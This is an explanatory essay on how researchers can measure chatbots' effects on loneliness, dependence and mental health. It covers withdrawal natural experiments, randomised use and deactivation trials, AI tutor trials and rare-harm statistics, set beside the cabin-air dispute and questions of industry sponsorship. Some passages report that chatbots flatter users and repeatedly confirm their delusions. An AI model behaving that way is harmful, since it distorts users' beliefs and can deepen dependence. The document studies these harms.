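Researchers can compare the weeks after someone uses a product with that person's other weeks, without needing to find a similar person who never used it. This removes the influence of anything about the person that stays the same, such as their upbringing or personality. The method works well for many vaccine side effects, such as heart inflammation, because the date of a vaccination usually has little to do with whether the person was already about to develop the condition.

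People's moods can affect when they use a chatbot. Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister once a month, feels low for four days, and spends the first two evenings in long chats with a chatbot. A researcher who compared her days would find that she is always low the day after a long chat and usually fine the day after an evening without one. The same pattern would appear if the chatbot had no effect on her mood, or even if it shortened each low period from four days to three.

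If a woman uses a chatbot because a quarrel has upset her, and she is still distressed afterward, comparing her evenings with and without the chatbot can't show whether it contributed to her distress. Knowing the exact time of each chat doesn't help unless the researcher also knows about the quarrel. Researchers could avoid the problem by blocking the chatbot on randomly chosen evenings, because quarrels would then be no more common, on average, on evenings when it was available than on evenings when it was blocked.

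*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit data to match users of AI companions with non-users who had seemed about equally likely to take one up. It then compared how each group's language changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if distressed language rose by five points among users and by two among similar non-users, the estimated effect would be three points.

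*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study by an overlapping team found increases in several kinds of distressed language among users of AI companions. But users also told the researchers in interviews that companions had given them emotional support and a chance to rehearse social situations. The estimate assumes that users and the comparison group would have followed the same trend if neither had used a companion. That assumption fails if people tend to start using one just as their lives are getting worse, because matching people on their past doesn't account for what is about to happen to them.

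### When a company takes a chatbot away

In a natural experiment, an outside decision changes who can use a product, for reasons that have little to do with how each user feels at the time. Companies and governments make such decisions often, but researchers still need a group that the decision did not affect:

| Event | Possible comparison | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A new model reaches some countries a month before others | Changes among users in the early and late countries during that month | Both groups would otherwise have changed alike, and people in the late countries can't get the model early |
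| A company withdraws a model | Changes among its users and among users of other chatbots | Nothing else happened at the same time that affected only one group |
| A chatbot stops admitting under-18s | Changes among users just below and just above 18 | The two groups' lives would otherwise have changed alike, although many 18-year-olds are leaving school |
| A city bans AI in some of its schools | Changes in those schools and in similar schools without a ban | The schools were on similar trends, and students don't simply use AI at home |

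Events like these have already happened. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats by late November. In China, a ban on AI services "that lead to emotional dependence" took effect in July 2026, and some users told Sixth Tone that they felt an emotional void (*China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026). Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that New York City's school ban covers elementary and middle schools. The city's high schools could therefore provide a comparison, though an imperfect one because their students are older.

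An increase after a model's release is not enough to show that the model caused it. Dai and colleagues found that emotional forum posts became more common after GPT-4o's release, but they had no comparison group of similar users who went without the new model. Anything else that changed around the same time could have contributed.

Do and colleagues used a much larger natural experiment to study what happens when companies alter or withdraw chatbots that people use for companionship. They compiled 30 such disruptions, including the withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025, and had enough Reddit data to analyse 19. They collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from forums about the products, covering the period from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They then used software to search the text for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thinking, loneliness and grief.

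The method is called an interrupted time series. Its model for the score on each day is roughly:

expected score = usual level + earlier trend + movements in other forums + jump at the disruption + change in trend afterwards

The trend before the disruption shows where the score was heading anyway. The other forums, which covered films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, help account for news or seasons that affected people more widely. The estimated jump is the change at the date of the disruption that neither of these explains.

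On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thinking increased immediately, as did the emotional intensity of grief-related language. Several measures jumped more when a company removed something that had sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or the ability to have romantic conversations.

The timing makes it likely that the disruptions caused much of the change in what people posted. It is less clear how many people became more distressed. Angry or grieving users may have come to the forums while contented ones stayed away, which would change the average without changing anyone's mood. Do and colleagues also chose the events partly by their outcome. Unless a change cut off access completely, they included it only if users had reacted badly to it, so their average doesn't apply to product updates in general.

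Users' distress after a chatbot is withdrawn does not show whether it had been good or bad for them. People would be upset to lose a real source of comfort, but also something they had become unhealthily dependent on, as many smokers feel worse in their first two weeks without cigarettes. To tell comfort from dependence, researchers would have to follow the same users for months and check whether they ended up better or worse off than before the withdrawal.

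### Trials that give people a chatbot

Random assignment prevents the bias that arises when lonely people choose chatbots, because chance puts about as many lonely people in each group. It also balances causes that nobody measured. But it removes bias only from comparisons between the groups that the researchers randomised.

The best-known example is a trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

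Participants were slightly less lonely at the end, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. The study can't show that the chatbot caused either change, because every group used one. The researchers acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could have caused them.

Heavy users ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than light users, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. They did not randomise heavy use, though news readers might assume they did. Participants decided how long to continue after their five minutes, and someone having a bad month may have talked for longer. On the effects of heavy use, the trial therefore gives no better evidence than a survey that followed people for four weeks.

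For the same amount of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed, but this result has a less obvious weakness. The voices also led people to use the chatbot for longer, about six minutes a day instead of just over four. Matching people on time spent therefore compares fairly typical voice users with typists who used the chatbot unusually long, and who may differ in other ways. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, regardless of time spent, would keep the benefit of randomisation.

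Participants in the trial used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial is poor evidence about people who talk to an AI companion for several hours every night.

Researchers can also randomise how a chatbot behaves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 3,075 people. In a three-week experiment, people who used a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and became less satisfied with their real social lives. Most participants who could choose between styles preferred the sycophantic one. Results like these are more useful to engineers than an estimate of chatbots' average effect, because engineers can change how a chatbot behaves.

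*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment that randomised the dose, whereas participants in Fang and colleagues' trial chose their own. Researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it invite or discourage a personal relationship, at several strengths, and followed people over 20 daily sessions. The design tests whether more exposure has more effect, which is one of Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints.

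### Trials that take it away

Researchers can test the effects of chatbots by paying users to stop, which avoids deliberately exposing people to a suspected harm. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

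Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. These participants also saw people in person more often and felt better supported. Most participants had used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, so replacing friends with a chatbot probably doesn't explain the result. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of AI, while others mentioned having more free time or feeling more present in conversations. The trial found no significant effect on mood, general well-being or hours worked.

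An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is too small for most people to notice. But if loneliness follows a bell curve and every user's fell by that much, the share of users above the line that used to mark the loneliest 10% would drop to about 8.4%. Among 100 million users, that would be about 1.6 million fewer very lonely people, assuming the estimate is correct and applies to all of them. A diffuse harm could similarly be too small for most people to notice but affect many users.

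There are several reasons for caution:

- **Precision:** The researchers chose their sample to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found. Measuring people repeatedly made the estimate more precise, but if the test was two-sided, its p-value of 0.028 still implies a range of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. Studies that only just detect an effect also tend to exaggerate it.
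- **Dropout:** In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group. The first group stood to earn an $80 bonus and the second only $5.71, which may be why. If the less lonely members of the one-day group lost interest, those who remained would make the two-week break look better than it was. Reweighting the results for dropout gave similar estimates, but this can correct only for differences that the researchers measured.
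- **Expectation:** Everyone knew how long they had given up AI for. People who have read that chatbots cause loneliness may expect to feel better without one, much as crews who expect fumes to harm them may feel worse. The one-day break in the control group was meant to reduce this problem, but probably did not remove it.
- **Who took part:** Participants had to accept $40 a week to stop using AI, which excluded people who valued it more than that.

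In the two-week group, 81% of those who completed the final survey had fully complied with the request to stop. Excluding the others would have undone the randomisation, because people who can give up a chatbot for two weeks may differ from people who can't. Zhao and colleagues kept everyone in their randomly assigned group. Their main estimate is therefore the effect of being asked to stop, and the effect of actually stopping could be somewhat larger.

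Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was still there, at 0.16 standard deviations among the people who answered. If that is right, it is a problem for trials that switch the same person's chatbot on and off, because the benefit of an "off" week would carry over into the next "on" week and make the two conditions look more alike than they are.

Trials of individuals also can't show what happens when a whole community changes its use of AI. A participant who gives up AI can ask a colleague for help, but the colleague may be busy using a chatbot. If everyone in an office stopped at once, people might help each other more, or they might become too busy to answer questions. To find out, researchers would have to randomise whole offices or schools.

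### Three AI tutors, three results

Randomised trials of AI tutors show why even a well-run trial can't settle whether "AI" improves or weakens learning. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind), *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low) and *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues) all reported trials in 2026, with very different results.

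| Trial | Students | How they used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | School students in Sierra Leone | Teachers led sessions with a Gemini tutor for eight weeks | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Khan Academy lessons with an AI tutor, which students seldom used | Small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor |
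| Liu and colleagues | Students of 30 instructors at a US university | Access to an AI tutor in their course | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

If the Tennessee tutor added nothing, the average of the three effects is close to zero, but that average doesn't describe the effect in Sierra Leone or at the American university. The trials differed in the students' ages, the subject, the teacher's role, the tutor and the way researchers measured learning, so comparing them can't show which of these differences mattered. One plausible explanation is that a teacher in Sierra Leone kept students working on the problems, while university students could let the tutor do some of the work for them. A further trial could test this by giving every student the same tutor and randomising only the supervision.

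"AI use" is therefore too broad to be a single exposure. A claim about harm to learning needs to specify the product and version, what students do with it, for how long, and who supervises them. The Tennessee trial also shows that giving students a tutor is different from getting them to use it. If students ignore a tutor, it can't do them much harm or good, and a trial of it provides little evidence about the effects of daily use.

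### A harm too rare for a trial

Trials of a few hundred or a thousand people can detect a modest change in something everyone has, such as a loneliness score, but they are almost useless for rare events. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people have a severe mental health crisis each year without a chatbot, and using one raises the risk by half, to 1.5 in 1,000. In a year-long trial with 500 people in each group, the expected number of cases would be 0.5 without the chatbot and 0.75 with it. The chance that neither group would have any cases is more than one in four.

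A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the chatbot (0.001) and p₂ the risk with it (0.0015). The required sample is about 78,000 people per group, or 157,000 in all, more than ten times the number of crew members Klerlein and Dubiez compared. Yet if 1.2 billion people used the chatbot for a year, it would cause 600,000 extra crises. A trial of 1,000 people that found no difference would not be evidence against a harm of that size.

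A case-control study, the design Gee wanted for aircrew illness, is a cheaper way to look for a rare harm. Researchers would compare earlier use of the chatbot among people who have had a crisis and similar people who haven't. If half the population uses the chatbot and the risks are as above, about 60% of those who had a crisis would be users, compared with 50% of the others. By the same formula, 385 people in each group would be enough to detect this difference.

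That is a reduction of more than 99%, but it requires giving up randomisation. People who were about to have a crisis may have turned to the chatbot because they already felt unwell, and afterwards they may remember their use differently from healthy people. Chat records could correct faulty memories and, if it is known when the first symptoms began, show whether the use started before them.

A chatbot company could also run a trial large enough to detect the harm by giving a safer version to 78,000 randomly chosen users and comparing them with 78,000 others. Chat logs alone often don't show who had a crisis, but in countries with good national registers, the company could find out by linking both groups to their hospital records, with their consent.

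Researchers can also study a more common event that comes before the crisis, such as a chatbot repeatedly confirming a delusion. Such a study needs far fewer people, but a safer version of the chatbot that halves the number of these conversations might not halve the number of crises. Researchers would first have to show that the conversations lead to crises and don't merely accompany them.

### What users would have done instead

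Whether a chatbot appears harmful also depends on what researchers compare it with. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial of nearly 300 first-semester university students. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted every day with an AI companion designed to be supportive, and a third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became measurably less lonely. The AI companion group did no better than the journal group.

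The companion did no detectable harm or good compared with the journal, but it was a worse way to spend the time than texting the fellow student. Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on what lonely students would do without a chatbot. Outside a study, few of them have someone to match them with a fellow student to text.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to the companion chatbot Replika with people who played word games. Both groups had a daily task, so simply having something to do can't explain a difference between them. But Replika's users might not choose word games if it disappeared. According to Gault, six in ten of the young people Gallup surveyed often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, so for many of them scrolling would be a more realistic alternative.

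Suppose a chatbot takes up one evening a week for each of 100 people. Without it, 30 of them would have seen friends and 70 would have scrolled through videos alone. On a well-being scale, an evening with the chatbot is two points worse than an evening with friends and one point better than scrolling. The first group loses 60 points and the second gains 70, so the chatbot does slightly more good than harm. If 40 people would have seen friends and 60 would have scrolled, the losses would be 80 points and the gains 60, so the same chatbot would do more harm than good.

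The average effect also hides differences between users. In both versions of the example, some users are worse off and others are better off. If a company could tell them apart, it could help the first group without taking anything from the second. Before a trial randomly assigns people to groups, researchers can ask them how they would normally spend the time, then estimate the effect separately for those who would have been with friends and those who would have been alone.

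The same question applies to practical benefits. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI did not significantly change how long people worked, but did not measure how much people got done. Someone who asked a colleague for help instead may have enjoyed the company, but it may have taken an hour of both people's time. A psychiatric patient who couldn't ask a chatbot about symptoms at three in the morning might call a nurse on a helpline, or might have nobody to ask until the next appointment.

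## Who funds the studies and who holds the data

A chatbot company is often the only organisation that could run a large trial of its own product, and it has the most to lose from a bad result. It can make a good result more likely without falsifying anything. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) describes how drug companies can do this by influencing the question, the design and conduct of the study, the analysis, the choice of results to report and the "spin" on the conclusions. Controlling access to data is another way, because researchers can study only the records they are allowed to see.

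| Choice | How it could favour an airline | How it could favour a chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Ask whether cabin air is as clean as office air, not whether fumes make crews ill | Ask whether users are satisfied, not whether they see less of their friends |
| Comparison | Use exposure limits meant for healthy workers on the ground | Compare the chatbot with word games, not with time spent with friends |
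| Sampling time | Sample ordinary flights | Study only the first week of use |
| Outcome | Measure one form of the oil additive TCP | Count messages that encourage self-harm, but ignore dependence |
| Publication | Leave an awkward measurement out of the report | Publish only the favourable trials |
| Access | Decide which flights researchers may join | Decide which conversations researchers may read |

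Many of these choices also have innocent explanations. Researchers sample ordinary flights because they can't know in advance which flights will have a leak. People who blame the product also make convenient choices, such as surveying volunteers.

Selective publication can reverse a result even if every study is sound. Suppose a chatbot increases its users' loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and the company that makes it runs 20 trials with 200 people in each group. Chance typically moves each estimate up or down by about 0.10, so around three of the 20 trials will show no increase in loneliness. If the company publishes only those three, their average will show a decrease in loneliness of about 0.05 standard deviations.

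### Two government studies of cabin air

Public bodies paid for the two best-known cabin-air sampling studies in Europe, but people who distrust the official research sometimes treat it as industry research. In a submission to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Michaelis (2010) accused the agency of "a significant industry bias".

The UK Department for Transport commissioned the first of the two cabin air studies from Cranfield University. According to Villiers (2011), in *Written statement to Parliament*, it did so because the Committee on Toxicity had recommended such a study. Crump, Harrison and Walton (2011) reported the results in *Aircraft Cabin Air Sampling Study; Part 1 of the Final Report*. EASA commissioned the second study, which Schuchardt, Bitsch and colleagues (2017) reported in *Preliminary cabin air quality measurement campaign*.

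| | Cranfield study | EASA study |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | UK Department for Transport | EASA |
| Who carried it out | Cranfield University and two contract laboratories | The Fraunhofer Institute for Toxicology and Experimental Medicine, and Hannover Medical School |
| Airlines' role | Five carriers let researchers on board | Lufthansa, Condor and British Airways were subcontractors |
| Flights | 100, all on aircraft with bleed air | 61 on aircraft with bleed air, eight on the Boeing 787 |
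| Substances | TCP, tributyl phosphate (used in hydraulic fluid), five other organic compounds, carbon monoxide, ultrafine particles | TCP and other organophosphates, aldehydes, other volatile compounds, carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide, ozone |
| Main result | No detectable TCP in over 95% of samples; nothing measured exceeded the available health and safety limits | Traces of TCP but none of the ortho forms; air similar to that in other indoor places |
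| Fumes | Smells on 38 flights, none of which led to a formal airline report | Raised TCP on three flights, with no reported smell |

The Cranfield team took good precautions against bias. On each flight, one laboratory took the samples and the other analysed them, knowing very little about where each sample had come from. *Aircraft Cabin Air Sampling Study; Part 2 of the Final Report* (2011) gives the measurements for each flight, so critics can reanalyse them.

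The smells in that study were mostly mild. The most common description was "oil" or "oily", which 26 people used, and four people reported a headache. The researchers took 30 extra samples when they or their instruments noticed a change in the air, and these contained no more of the target substances than routine samples did. That is evidence against the idea that a faint smell of oil in the cockpit always means a large dose of TCP. However, one sample contained more tributyl phosphate than anyone had reported in a home, and on five flights the number of ultrafine particles briefly exceeded the instrument's range. These readings were unusual, but they don't show that the air was dangerous.

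EASA's study found that average TCP was higher on the Boeing 787, at 0.020 micrograms per cubic metre, than on aircraft with bleed air, at 0.009. Since the 787 takes no cabin air from its engines, the TCP must have had another source, such as furnishings or electronics. A trace of TCP in a cabin therefore doesn't prove that oil has leaked into the air supply.

On two Airbus A340s and one A320, TCP rose in a way that background contamination could not explain. Single phases of those three flights accounted for 43% of all the TCP found on aircraft with bleed air. The highest concentration was 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre, during descent and landing. Schuchardt and colleagues calculated from this that about 290 milligrams of oil had entered the cabin. Nobody on board reported a smell. The oil could have come from an engine, the auxiliary power unit or old deposits in the ducts.

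Schuchardt and colleagues also found no continuous oil leak from the seals, and concluded that any such leak must have been too small to raise TCP above their detection limit of 0.002 micrograms per cubic metre. This doesn't rule out a lifelong low exposure to oil, but it limits how large that exposure could be on aircraft like those they sampled.

### Would either study have caught a serious leak?

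Neither study captured a serious fume event. In 2010, before either appeared, Michaelis had objected that nearly all air monitoring took place in normal conditions and that many projects were not designed to catch contamination. That objection fairly described an earlier project for the same British working group that oversaw the Cranfield study. The *CabinAir Final Report* (2006) states that the project's purpose was to obtain data from scheduled flights, not to monitor any "unusual circumstances".

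The objection is less fair to the Cranfield study's design, because the researchers carried a detector and were ready to take an extra sample as soon as anything changed. But 100 flights were far too few. If oil smells occur on 1 in 2,000 flights, as Bagshaw estimated, a sample of that size has about a 5% chance of including even one. Researchers would need to sample about 6,000 flights for a 95% chance, and more to capture a severe event rather than just a smell.

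Schuchardt and colleagues largely accept this. They write that more sampling of the same kind is unlikely to capture a real event and that relying on "luck alone" would be unwise. They recommend simulating oil leaks in a real aircraft on the ground and, if that proves safe, exposing volunteers.

They also reply with a calculation for a case they consider highly unlikely, in which an A340 engine loses 100 grams of oil in ten minutes and all of it reaches the cabin. The concentration of ToCP, the form of TCP that toxicologists have studied most, would peak at about 12 micrograms per cubic metre. They judge this exposure too low and too brief to matter.

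But the calculation assumes that ToCP makes up only 0.5% of the TCP. By the same arithmetic, total TCP would peak at about 2,400 micrograms per cubic metre, about 1,600 times the highest level on any flight they sampled. Even if only a tenth of the oil got through, the sampled flights would be a poor guide to the event. The calculation also leaves out the other substances that heated oil gives off, and Burdon and colleagues argue that ToCP is the wrong form of TCP to worry about.

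A related dispute is over what to compare the measurements with. Michaelis argues that workplace limits don't apply on aircraft, where air pressure is lower, crews may work for 14 hours or more, people breathe mixtures of chemicals and many passengers are not healthy workers. Schuchardt and colleagues also used guidelines for indoor air, which are stricter because they are designed for exposure 24 hours a day and for children and sick people. Using these guidelines addresses the objections about long shifts and vulnerable passengers, but not those about pressure and mixtures.

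The EASA study's conclusions go further than its measurements. Schuchardt and colleagues write that even a severe leak would pose no danger to anyone on board, and that the debate about aerotoxic syndrome is "completely incomprehensible". Yet they also describe the exposure data as incomplete and want a human experiment to settle the question. The Cranfield team was more careful and limited its conclusion to the conditions it encountered.

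Researchers have since begun to fill the gap. EASA's follow-up project, FACTS, was meant to assess contamination events as well as routine flights, and the FAA ran tests on a Boeing 747 with deliberately contaminated bleed air.

### Who has an interest in the answer

Both studies had government money but still depended on the airlines, because researchers needed permission to board. A British minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport* describes "close cooperation with airlines" in all four of the department's cabin air studies. The Cranfield researchers arranged each flight in advance, so an airline could have sent them to its best-maintained aircraft. There is no evidence that any did, but letting the researchers choose flights at random on the day would have been a simple precaution.

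British Airways was a subcontractor to the EASA study and later cited it when journalists asked about fumes on its aircraft, according to Paddle Your Own Kanoo's *Are Aircraft Fume Events Something to be Concerned About?*. The airline accurately described the work as research that EASA had commissioned but didn't mention its own role. The UK Civil Aviation Authority cites the same study. Regulators have an interest in the findings because they certified the aircraft. Scientists who advise manufacturers or testify for airlines also have an obvious interest.

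The other side has interests too. Michaelis stopped flying and lost her medical certificate after repeated exposure to fumes. When she wrote to EASA, she was head researcher for the Global Cabin Air Quality Executive, a campaign group. That group organised the *2017 International Aircraft Cabin Air Conference*, where Gee presented his case for a causal link and Heutelbeck described her patients. The conference's supporters included several unions and Pall Aerospace, a company developing cabin air filters. One of the unions, Unite, was backing 51 High Court cases against five UK airlines, according to Paddle Your Own Kanoo. Adriaensen, who found oil or other fluids in about half of the official investigations, worked for a German pilots' union.

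Someone's interest in a dispute is a reason to check their work, not to assume it is wrong. Michaelis was right that ordinary flights provide little evidence about severe leaks, and this would be true whoever had paid her. She also alleged, more seriously, that a leading manufacturer had found TCP above the limit for its own factory and left this out of its published reports. If true, this would be a clear example of selective publication, but the allegation needs stronger support because it is more serious and comes from one party to the dispute. It also concerns a manufacturer's study, not either of the government ones.

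### How much sponsorship matters in medicine

Medical researchers have measured the effect of funding by comparing thousands of studies. The best-known review is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017. It combined 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

| Outcome | Industry-funded studies compared with others (ratio) | 95% confidence interval |
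|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harm favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 industry-funded ones would. The usual quality checks would not reveal this difference, because industry-funded studies randomised patients as well as the others and were better at concealing who received which treatment.

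The third row matters most for anyone monitoring harm, and it is the least certain. Cochrane summarises it as "similar harms results", but the estimate rests on only four papers. The interval runs from favourable results on harm being about a third less common in industry-funded studies to nearly three times as common. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, told Medical Xpress that the review provided "definitive evidence" of bias. The review's own grades for the evidence were moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harm.

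The ratios don't prove that the money changed the results, either. A company may fund trials of drugs that really are better, or compare its drug with a weak rival. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs but had different funders. The drug company Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

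Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker paid for the trial. Selective publication explained most of the gap, which shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Trial length, dose and patient type did not explain it. So the published record as a whole was misleading, even though the average industry trial may have been run honestly.

Readers can seldom check the results of industry-funded trials themselves. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding, and data from only five were available to others. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both percentages are probably higher than in trials generally, because doctors cite trials of successful treatments more often.

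None of these numbers can be used to correct a study of chatbots or cabin air, because nearly all the solid evidence is about whether medicines work. A company's incentive to find a benefit may differ from its incentive to miss a harm.

### What only the developers can see

In the cabin air dispute, the most important measurements don't exist. UK airlines reported contaminated air 309 times in the year to May 2014, and a minister told Parliament that nobody kept records of the chemicals involved because aircraft could not carry suitable equipment. More independent funding wouldn't have uncovered any such records. Chatbot companies, by contrast, record a great deal, but outsiders can't see most of it.

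| What the company holds | What it could help to answer | What outsiders use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | How often a chatbot confirms a delusion | Donated chat logs and forum posts |
| Usage figures | How many people are exposed, and for how long | Surveys and web traffic |
| Experiments on users | Whether a new version changes behaviour | Trials with paid volunteers |
| Unpublished results | Whether the published studies are typical | Leaks and lawsuits |

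Many of the most informative studies of chatbots therefore involve the companies. OpenAI researchers helped run the trial of 981 ChatGPT users, Anthropic staff worked on the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues had to rely on OpenAI's own tests to measure the quality of ChatGPT's responses. Zhao and colleagues used no company data, but their trial had only 625 participants.

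Companies sometimes publish unflattering results. OpenAI chose to publish the share of users whose conversations showed signs of suicidal planning, and the Anthropic study found that users liked some of the conversations most likely to distort their beliefs. Still, outsiders can't tell whether such results are typical of what the companies know.

The three trials of AI tutors show how hard it is to recognise a sponsorship effect. The most favourable result came from Google DeepMind, which makes the tutor it tested. Sponsorship could explain this, but the trials also differed in many other ways. Oostrom's method would give a clearer answer if several teams with different funders tested the same tutor on similar students.

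### The results that Meta did not publish

The best-documented dispute about withheld findings concerns social media. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) describes Project Mercury, a study Meta ran in 2020 with the survey firm Nielsen. According to internal documents quoted in a lawsuit by US school districts, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

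The filing alleges that Meta then stopped the research and told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Internally, it blamed the findings on the "existing media narrative" about the company, although one employee insisted that they were valid. The documents were not public when the allegations appeared, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had chosen the quotations.

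Meta's objection has some basis, because expectation could have influenced the participants, as in the trial in which people gave up AI. But the company could address this by designing a better study or publishing the result with a warning, rather than discard it. A company that discards unwelcome results because of what participants had heard should apply the same standard to results it likes.

Later court cases revealed more of what the company knew. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports a former Meta data scientist's testimony that the company refused to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default because of its effect on core metrics. Without the usage figure in that headline, an outsider might have assumed the reminder protected every teenager who had access to it.

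According to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, a senior Meta analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its research private because he had seen during a famous leak that others would misinterpret and misrepresent it. The worry is reasonable, but less persuasive coming from a company that tried to influence outside researchers. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta set a goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to worsening mental health.

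In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, which are separate plaintiffs from the school districts (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The case shows that a company can hold relevant evidence for years before the public learns of it, perhaps through a lawsuit. It does not show that AI companies are hiding similar results, and the settlement does not establish whether Project Mercury was sound.

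### Outside assessors inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

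It is unclear whether either arrangement allows the assessors to study loneliness, dependence or other harm to users. That work would require different access from testing a model for dangerous behaviour: usage figures, real conversations and permission to contact users afterwards.

Even a narrow redaction could hide how common a harm is. If an assessor found that 12,000 people a week showed signs of a chatbot-related illness, but the company redacted the number of users as a trade secret, readers couldn't calculate the harm rate or compare the product with its competitors. A delay could be as much of a problem for a product that changes every few months. An agreement could prevent both problems by naming in advance the figures the company may not redact and the longest delay it may request.

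### Four ways to reduce a sponsor's influence

**Pooled funding.** Companies could pay into a common fund, with an independent board choosing the questions and the researchers. No company could then reward a team for a convenient answer. But researchers would still need the companies' cooperation to get data. When a society of heating and ventilation engineers sponsored an American study of aircraft cabin conditions, the researchers still thanked three airlines for making the work possible, according to an FAA report. Chatbot researchers would be similarly dependent unless companies had to contribute data as well as money.

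**Registered protocols.** Researchers can publish their main outcome and planned analysis before they collect data, so that others will know if the results never appear. Of the four remedies, this one has the most direct evidence behind it. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005, although other research practices changed around the same time. Oostrom also recommends making companies publish all their results, according to Drug Discovery News.

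AI companies constantly test small changes on users, and registering every test of a new button colour would be pointless. A registration rule could be limited to experiments that measure users' health, relationships or dependence. A company could then avoid the rule by not measuring these outcomes, so regulators would have to require some of the measurements, at least for the most widely used chatbots.

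**Mandated data access.** The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying certain systemic risks. A similar rule for chatbots would need stronger privacy protection, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't post online. Researchers could send their analysis to the company's computers and receive only totals, but an outside auditor would have to confirm that the company ran it on the complete data. Logs don't show what happens to users after a conversation, so researchers would also need to survey users, with their consent.

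**Adversarial collaboration.** People who disagree can design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each of them. This would suit the human experiment that Schuchardt and colleagues proposed. They hoped it would end a "misguided discussion", which suggests that they already expected to find no harm, and campaigners would have little reason to trust a study that Schuchardt's group designed alone. If Burdon and colleagues helped choose the oil, the blood tests and the timing of the samples, either side would find the result much harder to dismiss. An ethics committee might still refuse to allow the experiment.

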